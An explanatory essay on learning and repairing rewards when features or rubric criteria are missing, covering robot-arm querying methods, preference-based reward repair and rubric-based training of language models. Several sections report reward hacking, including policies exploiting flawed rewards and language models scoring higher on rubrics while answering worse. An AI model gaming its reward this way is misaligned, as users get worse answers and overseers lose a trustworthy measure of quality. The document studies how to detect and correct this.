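Economists have the same difficulty with surveys in which people choose between options described by several attributes. In *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022) asked 404 health workers to choose between jobs that differed in six attributes, including salary and workload. A common statistical model, which assumes that everyone who attends to an attribute values it the same amount, implied that all of the community health workers had ignored salary and 72% had ignored the chance to improve people's health. When the researchers let tastes vary from person to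 person, both figures fell to zero, although the estimated share who ignored workload was still 68%. The second model also fitted the choices better.

That model separates people who give an attribute no weight from people who give it a little, but it requires data from about 200 people and an assumed shape for the distribution of their tastes. It doesn't show why someone's weight is zero. *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?* distinguishes people who ignore an attribute because it is irrelevant to them from people who ignore it to simplify a complicated choice. A robot with one user doesn't have data from 200 other people, but it can ask its user directly.

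### Why attention shows up in the variance

Asking about every feature would waste the person's time, so the robot first has to find the ones it is unsure about. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), which Merker and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in July 2026, measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Someone watching the cup's angle will keep it nearly the same every time, but if they aren't thinking about a laptop, the distance to it will vary with the arm's path.

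Roboticists have used this kind of evidence before. *Learning Task Priorities from Demonstrations* (2017) used the variability of demonstrations to infer how to prioritize a robot's tasks, and *Shades of Success* (2026) describes several methods that use consistency to find the variables that matter. ASQ differs in that it asks the person about a feature that varies a lot, instead of treating the variation as proof of indifference.

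The Boltzmann model shows when the signal works. Suppose the possible paths are spread evenly over a feature that runs from 0 to 10.

| β × weight | Average value in demonstrations | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 |

When the product is 1, demonstrations cluster near the upper limit and the variance drops to about an eighth. When it is 0.1, the person slightly favours high values and the variance hardly changes.

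The variance drops only if attention makes the values bunch up near a limit. If the possible values followed a normal curve, attention would raise the average but leave the variance unchanged, because multiplying a normal curve by an exponential only shifts it. If high values are rare, attention can increase the variance by producing a mixture of common low values and rare high ones. Low variance therefore doesn't always indicate attention, and the relationship has to be checked for each feature.

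ASQ does this by simulation. For every possible subset of the features, a simulated person attends to the features in the subset, with β at 80 on the robot arm task, and ignores the rest, with β at 0. This person gives 20 demonstrations. The researchers draw ten of them at random, 500 times, and record each feature's variance each time. They then fit two chi-squared curves per feature, one to the variances when the simulated person attended to it and one to the variances when the person didn't. They report that the feature values weren't normally distributed, so the problem of a variance that never changes doesn't necessarily arise. If it did, the two curves would coincide and the robot would learn nothing from the variance.

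### From variances to a list of doubtful features

Given ten real demonstrations, the robot computes each feature's variance and reads off the height of both curves at that value. These numbers are invented:

| Feature | Height of "attended" curve | Height of "not attended" curve | Probability that the feature is underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of cup | 0.30 | 0.03 | 9% |
| Height above table | 0.12 | 0.08 | 40% |
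| Distance to laptop | 0.02 | 0.10 | 83% |

The last column assumes that both possibilities were equally likely beforehand. ASQ scores whole sets of features by multiplying the relevant heights and picks the most probable set. Here, the laptop feature alone is most probable at 45%, followed by the laptop and height features together at 30%. The robot then asks only about the laptop, although there is a 40% chance that it should also have asked about height.

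Multiplying the heights treats the variances as independent, given which features the demonstrator attended to. The researchers acknowledge that features are often correlated in practice. If the laptop is next to a person and the demonstrator carefully avoids that person, the distance to the laptop will also be steady, and the robot will count it as taught.

A feature nobody cares about, such as distance to a fork, also varies widely. ASQ therefore filters the list with a language model, GPT-5.2, before checking variances. The model gets a description of the task and judges one feature at a time. The prompt tells it to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and to drop the feature if this is unclear.

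This avoids questions about forks, but it also removes unusual concerns. The test list includes distance to a bowl as a distraction. If the user cared about the bowl because it was a gift from his grandmother, the filter would probably still drop that feature before the robot checked whether he had steered around the bowl in every demonstration. *Masked IRL* (2025) also uses a language model to decide which parts of the state are irrelevant, but it bases the decision on demonstrations paired with an instruction, in which the user could mention the bowl. It then trains the reward to be unaffected by the irrelevant parts.

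### Using two sets of demonstrations

The robot names the doubtful features in a fixed sentence, such as that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on them. It now has two sets of demonstrations from someone whose attention was on different things. ASQ gives each set its own β values:

| | Named features | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstrations | Low β | High β |
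| Demonstrations after the question | High β | Low β |

The weights are the same for both sets, and the robot looks for those that maximise

[sum over first demonstrations of log P(path | w, first βs)] + [sum over later demonstrations of log P(path | w, later βs)]

Suppose the person's weights are 0.8 on the laptop and −0.6 on height. They attended only to height in ten demonstrations, then only to the laptop in five later ones. If each feature's average shifts in proportion to its product of β and weight, pooling all fifteen gives a laptop weight of (10 × 0 + 5 × 0.8) ÷ 15, or about 0.27, and a height weight of (10 × −0.6 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15, or −0.4. The robot would wrongly conclude that height matters more. With a high β of 1 and a low β of 0, the two-set method recovers 0.8 and −0.6. The researchers tuned the actual β values on simulated people.

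In simulation, a person gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the four features for the cup task, and then up to five more on request. The researchers scored each learned reward by the average true reward of the 20 test paths it ranked highest, scaled by the range of true rewards over all the test paths. When the first ten demonstrations ignored one feature, ASQ did better than asking about features chosen at random, whichever feature was ignored. ASQ also did better when they ignored two, though the size of the advantage depended on the pair. The advantage persisted when the researchers added the apple, bowl, fork and marker to the feature list and let GPT-5.2 filter it.

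When the underspecified feature was height above the table, the robot scored well before asking anything, because paths that did well on the other three features also tended to be low. A feature can therefore be underspecified without lowering the robot's score much, and the variance doesn't show when this is the case.

These simulated people either ignored a feature completely or attended to it fully, like those used to build the reference curves. This made detection easier than it would be with someone who pays only partial attention to the laptop, whose variance would fall somewhere between the two curves.

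### What people did when the robot named a feature

Twelve people then taught a real Franka arm to carry a mug, each giving demonstrations in three conditions. Before each condition, the researchers repeated that it mattered to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. In one condition the robot only asked for demonstrations, in another it first carried out the path that was best by its current estimate, and in the third it named the feature it was uncertain about. The underspecified feature was distance to a person in one task and distance to the laptop in the other.

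| Condition | Average change in scaled reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its path first | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |

The effect of condition was significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001), although 0.021 is only about 2% of the gap between the worst and best test paths. In the other two conditions, the extra demonstrations made the reward slightly worse.

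Most of the difference came from the two sets of β values, which the researchers used only when the robot had named a feature. When they dropped these values and pooled all the demonstrations, the condition with the named feature also fell to −0.017. When they used the values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183). They argue that this second comparison favors the other conditions, since a robot that hasn't directed someone's attention can't know where it was. That is fair, but the study gives little evidence that naming a feature improved the demonstrations themselves, rather than just telling the robot how to interpret them.

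After the robot named a feature, people's paths varied more on the other features, as expected if they stopped attending to them. In the task about distance to a person, for example, the standard deviation of laptop distance across participants was 3.36 times as large as without guidance. But participants also differed more on the named feature. The standard deviation of distance to a person rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099, while the average rose only from 0.412 to 0.418.

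The researchers think people understood the request in two ways. Some showed the robot how to stay as far away as possible, and others showed it a comfortable working distance, which was closer than they had gone before. The researchers suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour. This would settle the ambiguity, but the robot would already have to know the behaviour it was asking about.

Watching the robot's path was a less reliable guide, and participants often misjudged which feature was the problem. Still, five preferred to see the path, five preferred the named feature and two preferred no guidance. Workload didn't differ significantly between conditions.

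The robot always named the right feature because the researchers chose it. They also combined each person's demonstrations with a fixed initial set. The study therefore tested what happens after a correct diagnosis, but not whether the variances of a real person's demonstrations would produce a correct diagnosis.

The method also relies on people attending to what they were asked about, and it can be risky to assume that their input concerns only the intended feature. Losey and colleagues had a robot attribute each push to a single feature. This clearly helped when every weight was wrong, but when only one was wrong, the robot ended up with a better cup angle and a worse distance from the table than with the ordinary update.

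### Replacing demonstrations with comparisons

With ASQ, a person who struggled to demonstrate a feature has to demonstrate it again. In October 2026, the same three researchers proposed using pairwise comparisons instead, so the person only has to choose between paths the robot produces. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot reuses ASQ's diagnosis to sort its features into well taught, underspecified and irrelevant.

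It needs the diagnosis because its belief after the demonstrations is a poor place to start. If the person ignored the laptop, ordinary inference can be fairly sure that the laptop's weight is near zero, and the robot sees no reason to ask about it. So the robot approximates its belief about the weights with a normal distribution, then edits it group by group:

| Group | Centre of the new belief | Certainty |
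|---|---|---|
| Well taught | As learned from the demonstrations | As learned from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | 0 | None, so the belief is flat |
| Irrelevant | 0 | Close to that of a typical well-taught feature |

The length of the weight vector still can't exceed one, which keeps the flat part finite. The edit also removes any correlation between weights in different groups. GPT-5.2 judges each irrelevant feature ten times. If all ten answers are "irrelevant", the precision of the belief (one divided by its variance) equals the median precision among the well-taught features. If only seven are, the precision is 70% of that median.

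This is worse for learning about the grandmother's bowl than leaving it out of a question. Even if the user avoided the bowl in every demonstration, the edit replaces that evidence with a fairly firm belief that he doesn't care about it.

### Choosing the next comparison

The robot picks the pair of paths whose answer is expected to reveal the most about the weights. For each pair, it calculates how unpredictable the answer is overall and subtracts how unpredictable the answer would still be if the weights were known. The difference is the *information gain*, measured in bits. Without the subtraction, the robot would tend to pick pairs that are so hard to choose between that the answer is close to a coin toss whatever the weights are.

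Suppose the robot knows the weight on the laptop feature is 0.8 but thinks the weight on distance to a person is equally likely to be 1 or −1. With β = 1, three possible pairs compare as follows.

| Path A's advantage over B | Chance of A if the weight is 1 | Chance of A if it is −1 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 further from the laptop | 83% | 83% | 0 bits |
| 2 further from the person | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |
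| 2 further from the person, 3 further from the laptop | 99% | 60% | 0.20 bits |

The second pair is best because its two options differ only in what the robot doesn't know. The third is worse because the laptop makes A attractive under either weight. If the robot had kept a belief from careless demonstrations and considered only the weights 0.1 and −0.1, the second pair would offer just 0.007 bits, and the robot would have little reason to ask the question it most needs answered.

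Before each set of comparisons, the robot can also tell the person which feature it is uncertain about and ask them to focus on it. When the robot interprets their answers, it sets β to zero for every other feature, so the answers affect only its belief about the named feature.

### How much the edited belief helps

The researchers simulated the cup task and a second one, in which an arm carries a pointed utensil past a stove and a person and under a rack. Each task had four features that mattered and four that didn't. The researchers underspecified either one or two of the features that mattered, which gave 20 cases across the two tasks.

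On average over all 20 cases, the edited belief led to a higher scaled reward than standard active learning, which starts from the unedited belief. The gain was 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain in any case was 30.8%, after four comparisons in the utensil task, when distance to the person and the utensil's direction were both underspecified.

Several other versions help explain the gain. Approximating the belief by a normal distribution without editing it did worse than the standard method, so the approximation didn't cause the gain. Editing only the irrelevant features helped, but less than the full edit. The full edit also beat a robot that kept its old belief and chose questions about the underspecified features, which suggests that asking about those features isn't enough if the robot still holds the wrong belief.

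Here the robot had to make the diagnosis itself, and it sometimes made mistakes. When it mistook a well-taught feature for an underspecified one, as happened with height in the cup task, it reset a correct weight to zero and did worse until the comparisons restored the weight. With ASQ, the same mistake mainly leads to some unnecessary demonstrations.

With one underspecified feature, naming it improved the reward at first, but the reward declined after more comparisons. The answers kept confirming that the feature mattered without addressing how to trade it against the others, so its weight kept growing. The weight vector's length can't exceed one, so the other weights had to shrink. For example, if the weight on the person feature rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the maximum combined length of the remaining weights falls from 0.87 to 0.44. With two underspecified features, naming them made little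 difference to the edited belief's results. The researchers suggest widening the request as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested this.

### Twelve people answering comparisons

In a user study on the cup task, twelve people each answered ten comparisons per task in four conditions, with or without the edited belief and with or without the named feature. Both the edited belief (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001) and the named feature (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001) led to better rewards. They helped about equally, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002).

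Naming the feature also made the comparisons easier to answer and reduced workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants didn't significantly prefer having it named. Some found it helpful to know where to look, while one wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature over the rest, and another liked balancing the features without that guidance. These last two responses fit the decline in the simulations, since a person who considers only one feature can't tell the robot how to balance several.

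The researchers compared the workload with that in the Franka study, where other participants had moved the arm by hand after hearing which feature was uncertain. Physical demand was much lower with comparisons, 3.8 against 31.7 (p = 0.002). Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, a difference that was not significant.

This study again told the robot correctly which features the person had neglected, and the careless demonstrations came from a simulated person. Neither study required a robot to work out from a real person's demonstrations which features that person neglected. Participants also saw the paths only in simulation. An informative comparison often needs a bad option, such as a path that carries coffee right past someone's face, but a real arm with a safety filter would never show one.

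After simulating the teaching, the researchers ran some of the learned rewards on a Franka arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When distance to the cat had been underspecified, the standard method's best paths went much closer to the cat than those from the edited belief. With the stove, the visible difference was smaller than the scores suggested, because the feature measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the knife could pass close to the stove's edge and still score well. More comparisons about that feature's weight would not fix this, because the distance would still be measured from the centre.

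### A feature that never varied

*Robots That Know What to Ask* lists staying constant during training as one reason a feature may be underspecified. The variance test handles this case poorly. Suppose that in all ten demonstrations the laptop was at the far end of a long table, so every path the arm could take was 9.5 to 10 units away from it. The variance can't be much more than 0.02. If the reference curves come from rooms where the distance ranges from 0 to 10, as in the earlier table, typical variances are about 1 when the person attends to the distance and 8.3 when they don't. The robot would conclude that the person had carefully kept away from the laptop, and it would never ask about the laptop.

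The demonstrations contain almost no evidence about the weight on the laptop feature. A feature that is the same for every available path multiplies the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by the same number, so it cancels and any weight fits equally well. If the robot built its reference curves in the same room as the demonstrations, both curves would be near zero, and the robot would at least find the variance uninformative. The experiments avoided this problem because their simulated people could always choose among paths that differed on every feature.

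The edited belief may handle this better than ASQ does. For features treated as well taught, it keeps the uncertainty from the demonstrations, which is large for a constant feature. The rule for choosing comparisons could still select pairs that differ in distance to the laptop. But if the robot identified some other feature as the uncertain one, it would set the laptop's β to zero and learn nothing about the laptop from the answers.

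*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats lack of variation in the opposite way. A designer writes a reward for a simulated robot in a world of grass and dirt, and the robot then enters a world that also contains lava. Because lava never appeared in training, the robot remains uncertain whether lava is good or bad and plans cautiously enough to avoid it. A robot arm could treat the laptop with the same caution, or ask about it, if it first checked how much each feature could have varied in the room where it was taught.

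Consistent habits can also mislead the variance test. If someone lowers the cup in the same gradual way every time, as most of Bobu and colleagues' participants did, the variance will be low and the robot will treat height as a well-taught feature, even though the demonstrations are a poor guide to the weight height should have in the reward.

### A concern that isn't on the list

Both methods start from a list of candidate features, which a language model could supply, and the robot can ask only about features on that list. If the list includes distance to the laptop but not distance to a person, the woman behind the laptop will carry the cup around herself in much the same way each time, which also keeps the cup at a steady distance from the laptop. The robot then treats distance to the laptop as well taught, and the edited belief keeps both the wrong weight and the robot's confidence in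 it.

If she sits in different places during the demonstrations, the distance to the laptop will vary and the robot will probably ask about it. She can demonstrate again or choose between pairs of paths, but neither response lets her tell the robot that the laptop isn't the problem. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask whether the doubtful features matter at all before it collects more demonstrations. They intend this as a way to recognise indifference, but it would also let her reply that she doesn't mind about the laptop and wants the coffee kept away from her. FLEX can build a new feature from that kind of sentence.

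## Correcting a reward without naming what it lacks

To tell a robot what is wrong, the woman behind the laptop has to know what bothers her and put it into words. People can often say which of two motions they prefer without being able to do either. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use only such comparisons to repair a reward that someone has already written. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the written reward and learns a second function to add to it:

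repaired reward = written reward + correction

The written reward and the correction each assign a number to each *transition* (a state, the action the robot takes there and the next state). Because the correction is a neural network, it can in principle express any concern that depends on the robot's state, without anyone adding a feature first. If the written reward is mostly right, the network also has less to learn than one that learns the whole reward from raw states.

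### Which behaviour to compare

PBRR needs a *reference policy* as well as the written reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The reference policy can follow rough rules or imitate a few demonstrations, and it doesn't have to perform well.

In each round, the system trains a policy on the current reward and records trajectories from this policy and from the reference. A judge compares every trajectory from the trained policy with every trajectory from the reference, and the system refits the correction to all the comparisons collected so far. Training maximizes the reward, so the policy tends to find transitions that the reward overvalues, which the judge can then contrast with those from the reference.

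When the judge disagrees with the written reward, either the losing trajectory's reward is too high or the winning one's is too low. PBRR favours the first explanation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect people to write rewards that are accurate or too generous, because people misjudge how small rewards add up or overlook a way of exploiting them. The method therefore minimises

loss = comparison loss + λ × (average squared correction to both trajectories, where the written reward picks the judge's winner) + λ × (average squared correction to the winner, where it doesn't)

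The comparison loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other terms penalize changes to the rewards of trajectories that the written reward already ranks correctly and of any trajectory the judge prefers. When the written reward disagrees with the judge, the correction with the smallest penalty is therefore to lower the reward of the trajectory the judge did not prefer. λ shrinks as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the system can eventually raise rewards too if the written ones were too low.

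### A reward that forgets about spills

Suppose an engineer wants a robot arm to deliver coffee quickly and writes a reward of 3 for a fast movement, 2 for a medium one and 1 for a slow one. The arm lifts the cup off the shelf, then turns to carry it around a laptop. A fast turn spills coffee, which makes the outcome 6 points worse for the person, but the engineer didn't think of spills.

The robot's first policy mostly does everything fast. Because it still acts partly at random, it also produces two mixed trajectories. The reference does everything slowly.

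| Trajectory | Written reward | True reward | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast lift, fast turn | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Slow lift, fast turn | 4 | −2 | −1 |
| Fast lift, slow turn | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow lift, slow turn (reference) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The person ranks the reference above both trajectories with a fast turn and below the one with a fast lift and a slow turn. The simplest correction that fits these answers lowers the reward for a fast turn, here by 5, and keeps the written rewards for the other five possible movements. The robot's best plan is then a fast lift and a medium turn, with a total reward of 5. This is also the best plan under the true reward, although the person never saw a medium turn.

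Without the two extra terms, the system could fit the same answers by raising the slow turn's reward by 5. The robot would then always turn slowly and never try the medium turn.

Without the mixed trajectories, if the robot had shown only fast lifts with fast turns, the answers wouldn't reveal which movement was at fault, and the system might take 2.5 off each. The robot would then do everything at medium speed, for a true reward of 4. The person would prefer this to the reference, as the written reward predicts, so the system would have little reason to change anything else. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example, in which PBRR beats the reference but never finds the best option.

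They also construct a case where one change is enough. Of n options, the one the written reward ranks first is bad, but the one it ranks second is the best of all. A single comparison with the reference moves the bad option out of first place, whereas random pairs would take n/2 comparisons on average, or 50 with 100 options. This reduction depends on the written reward being right about nearly everything else.

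### What the theorems guarantee

One theorem bounds the total reward lost over T rounds relative to always using the best policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, the loss grows no faster than √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The theorem assumes that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that a trajectory's true reward is a weighted sum of known, bounded features. A missing feature would break the second assumption, unless the world is small enough to give every combination of state and action its own feature.

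The bound also requires PBRR to keep track of every policy that could still be the best. When a comparison with the reference would reveal too little, the system compares the two candidates it is most uncertain about. This is intractable for large problems, so the researchers left it out of their main experiments. They tested it separately for 50,000 rounds in three random six-state worlds, and the loss grew more slowly than √T in the second half of the rounds. For this test, they made the theory's margin of uncertainty much narrower, because at full width the method would not have ruled out any policy in a feasible time.

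The other theorem covers PBRR without this extra search. If the policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference. The theorem requires a judge who makes no errors, prefers the trajectory whose actions fall less far short of the best available ones, and compares all the trajectories that the two policies can produce. The repaired reward must also reproduce every answer. In the main experiments, the judge made random errors, compared total rewards instead, and saw only a sample of the trajectories, so the analysis does not fully cover them, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues state that it does.

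### Four rewards that go wrong

The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated tasks that others had used to study *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well under the written reward by doing something the reward's author didn't want.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Tomatoes look watered when the robot stands at a sprinkler | 361 |
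| Controlling cars that join a motorway | Rewards average speed, so the cars block the slip road | 361 |
| Giving insulin to a patient | Puts the cost of treatment before health | 1,521 |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |

The pandemic task is the clearest example of a missing feature. PBRR had to compensate for the omission without any input indicating that it concerned politics.

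After two rounds, PBRR did substantially better than every alternative on the tomato (722 comparisons), insulin (3,042) and pandemic (12,482) tasks. On the traffic task, after 722 comparisons, it tied with a method that learned a reward from scratch. With more comparisons, PBRR matched or beat all the alternatives on every task and always ended up better than the reference policy. Some alternatives eventually caught up, but their performance often rose and fell with additional comparisons, so a user without the true reward wouldn't know when to stop collecting them.

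In the tomato grid, the method that started from scratch had still not learned the task after 1,800 comparisons. It rewarded the robot for entering any square with a tomato, so the robot kept returning to the same one. Another method kept the written reward but made the policy stay close to the reference policy. This failed because the reference policy did not perform well enough.

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) independently proposed adding a learned correction to an existing reward, and its method was the closest competitor to PBRR. It uses the ordinary comparison loss and, in this test, compared only trajectories from the robot's own policy. In the tomato grid, those trajectories all headed for the sprinkler. The judge preferred the ones that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the system raised the reward along that route and the robot never explored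 the rest of the grid. Giving this method PBRR's loss let it match PBRR only on the traffic task, and PBRR did worse on all four tasks without that loss. Both the choice of comparisons and the limits on the correction therefore seem to matter.

### A judge who already knows the answer

All the answers in these experiments came from a program that knew the true reward and chose between whole trajectories with the Boltzmann formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that collecting so many answers from experts would cost too much. At 30 seconds each, the 12,482 pandemic comparisons would take one person about 104 hours. A person might also find it hard to compare two insulin records of 1,920 steps each. In the tomato grid, PBRR coped with slightly noisier answers but did worse when the researchers doubled the noise. Doubling the noise would, for example, lower the program's accuracy on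 a pair of trajectories from 90% to 75%.

The researchers also chose the network size and learning rate for PBRR and its competitors using data that included behaviour trained on the true reward. This was fair to the competitors, but nobody repairing a real reward would have such data.

Cao and colleagues tested an additive correction with people. Five volunteers answered 400 comparisons of a simulated arm opening a window. The arm started with a reward that measured only the distance between its hand and the object, and it learned faster and succeeded more often than with a method that had no initial reward. However, the screen showed a total reward for each option as a rough guide, so the volunteers weren't relying entirely on their own judgment. In a separate test with a simulated judge that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, the arm pressed a button in 98.8% of attempts with a handwritten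 initial reward and 16.0% without one.

### Taking the correction to another room

Suppose someone moves the laptop to the other end of the table, so the arm has to turn the opposite way. The written reward still gives 3 for a fast turn. The network has learned to penalise fast movement at certain joint angles, and it may return anything for angles that were not in its training data. If it returns zero, the arm spills coffee again and the person has to make more comparisons. If the cup was always full during the repair, the correction may also slow the arm down when the cup is empty.

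A feature that counted spills, with a weight of −6, would apply in both cases without further teaching. This works only if the robot can predict a spill and the feature measures what it is named for. A named feature can also fail in a new room, as shown by the laptop feature that responded to the middle of the table. But a person who knows what the feature should measure can test it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that repaired rewards could generally be used to train new policies in the same environments. Longer training gave equal or better results on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but it eventually made the policy worse on the insulin task. They therefore advise training new policies for no longer than during the repair.

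An unnamed correction is also hard to adjust. If the person dislikes both spills and the noise of a fast turn, the network combines the two into one number. If someone later puts a lid on the cup, the robot can't remove only the penalty for spills. With two named features, it would only need to set the weight on spills to zero. An engineer could try to name the correction afterwards by listing the transitions with the largest corrections and looking for what they share. That would be easy with six movements, but much harder with the 312 numbers that describe a state in the pandemic task.

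However, naming faults doesn't make a repair permanent. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that lists the behaviours a language model exploits during training and penalises each one. When the researchers instead retrained the reward model itself on examples of these behaviours, the language model found mostly new ways to exploit it. This supports repeating the repair as the policy changes, which PBRR also does.

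Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend PBRR when someone can write a reward that is flawed but informative. When they replaced the written reward with a random network in the tomato grid, PBRR no longer came close to the best performance, and they suggest learning from scratch in such cases. But a random reference policy worked about as well as the usual one.

The woman behind the laptop could use PBRR without mentioning her body. If the robot's state includes her position, varied comparisons could train the correction to penalise the area around her wherever she sits. Otherwise, the correction can only penalise the part of the room where she was sitting, and it will keep doing so after she moves.

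## Missing criteria in rubric rewards for language models

Developers also train language models with linear rewards. When no program can check an answer, as with medical advice, they often score it with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria in plain words. A second language model, the *judge*, marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). The reward is the weighted sum of these marks, usually divided by the largest possible total. Each criterion therefore works as a named feature with two values.

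The robot arm inferred its weights, and a missing feature skewed them. With a rubric, someone sets the weights directly, so a missing criterion has zero weight but doesn't skew the others. The harm comes from training, which pushes the model toward answers that score well, whether or not they are good.

### An answer with full marks

Suppose someone asks what to do after spilling coffee on a laptop. The rubric gives an answer 5 points for saying to turn the laptop off and unplug it, 3 for saying to drain it upside down, and 2 for saying to wait two days before using it. The last column below adds a fourth criterion, which gives 6 points if the answer doesn't suggest heating the laptop.

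| Answer | Score on three criteria | Score on four |
|---|---|---|
| A: gives all three pieces of advice | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: gives all three and suggests drying the laptop in a hot oven | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| C: forgets the wait but makes no mistakes | 0.80 | 0.88 |

GRPO, a common training method, has the model write several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more likely. With three criteria, the results for A, B and C are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, so training encourages B, the oven answer, as much as A, the good answer. With four criteria, the results are 1.07, −1.34 and 0.27, so training discourages B.

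### Higher scores and worse answers

The judge made no mistakes in this example, but real judges do, and a score can rise despite missing criteria or judge errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with either a weak or a strong judge, then had three leading models from different companies grade the same answers on the same rubrics. On medical questions with the weak judge, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

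Training with the strong judge improved the medical answers as measured by the rubric, but not overall. The three models used to compare answers picked the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but picked the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

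Mahmoud et al. suspect that the rubrics omitted too many faults. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 9% went to criteria about errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead. But the researchers didn't test whether adding criteria against such faults would help, and they trained only one model per setting.

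*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum instead. Because points are added together, a medical answer that misses the one urgent decision can regain the lost points by giving easy advice. In tests on an untrained model's answers, naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

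Training a four-billion-parameter model with the ordinary sum of points raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria withheld from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then trained another model on the same training criteria, word for word, but gave points only when an answer met every criterion in a group. This model scored 34.9 on the physicians' criteria, recovering about a third of the loss. Making answers 42% shorter brought the score to only 27.1.

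So summing the criteria causes part of the loss. Missing criteria may still contribute, since two thirds of the loss remained, and the physicians' criteria include requirements such as not burying a referral in a long text. The two explanations also overlap. No weighted sum of A and B can express the feature "meets both A and B", so a rubric that lists A and B separately lacks that feature.

### Finding criteria by comparing answers

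*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, October 2025) introduced OnlineRubrics, which looks for missing criteria during training. For each question, it takes eight answers from the current model and eight from a *control* model, which is either the model before training or the model from the previous training step. It pairs the answers and gives each pair, with the existing rubric, to OpenAI's o3-mini. o3-mini then lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with weights.

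A second language model query merges overlapping new criteria and combines their weights, leaving about eight per question. The judge then grades the answers on the original and new criteria together. The list of new criteria starts empty at every training step, so it doesn't keep growing, but the system has to find the same omission again each time.

If the current model suggests the oven and the control model doesn't, o3-mini could propose the fourth criterion. If both suggest it, their answers don't differ on this point, and the prompt forbids o3-mini from adding criteria based only on its own knowledge. The control model from before training should help with faults that training introduces, since its answers are less likely to have them.

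### What the theory guarantees

Rezaei and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and missing criteria. Training changes the model's parameters in the direction of a gradient, and leaving out criteria changes that direction. They prove that

error in the gradient ≤ S × (sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria)

Here S measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers change with its parameters. The bound holds because each mark is 0 or 1, so the missing part of an answer's reward can't exceed the total missing weight.

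Adding a true criterion with the right weight lowers the bound, but it can still increase the error. Suppose the rubric lacks two criteria worth 3 points each, one for explaining every step and one for staying under 100 words, and each of the model's answers meets exactly one of them. The missing part of the reward is then 3 for every answer, so the gradient is already correct. If o3-mini adds only the criterion for explanations, the bound falls from 6 to 3, but training now wrongly favours long answers. Adding a criterion that people don't care about introduces an error of its own, because that criterion isn't part of the true reward.

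### Results against fixed rubrics

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 1,500 general questions and 1,864 expert questions in science and mathematics. The last column below shows the version whose control model came from the previous training step. The second-to-last column shows a variant in which o3-mini proposed criteria from one answer at a time.

| Test | Untrained model | Fixed human-written rubrics | Criteria from single answers | OnlineRubrics |
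|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rubrics, score | 55.4 | 61.0 | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 48.1 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 56.5 |
| Expert rubrics, score | 33.6 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 34.7 | 36.2 | 33.6 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 79.2 | 79.9 | 78.3 | 80.5 |

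AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare answers to general requests, while GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K contain science and mathematics questions with known answers. OnlineRubrics beat fixed rubrics on every test. The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 when scores are adjusted for answer length, so longer answers may account for much of it.

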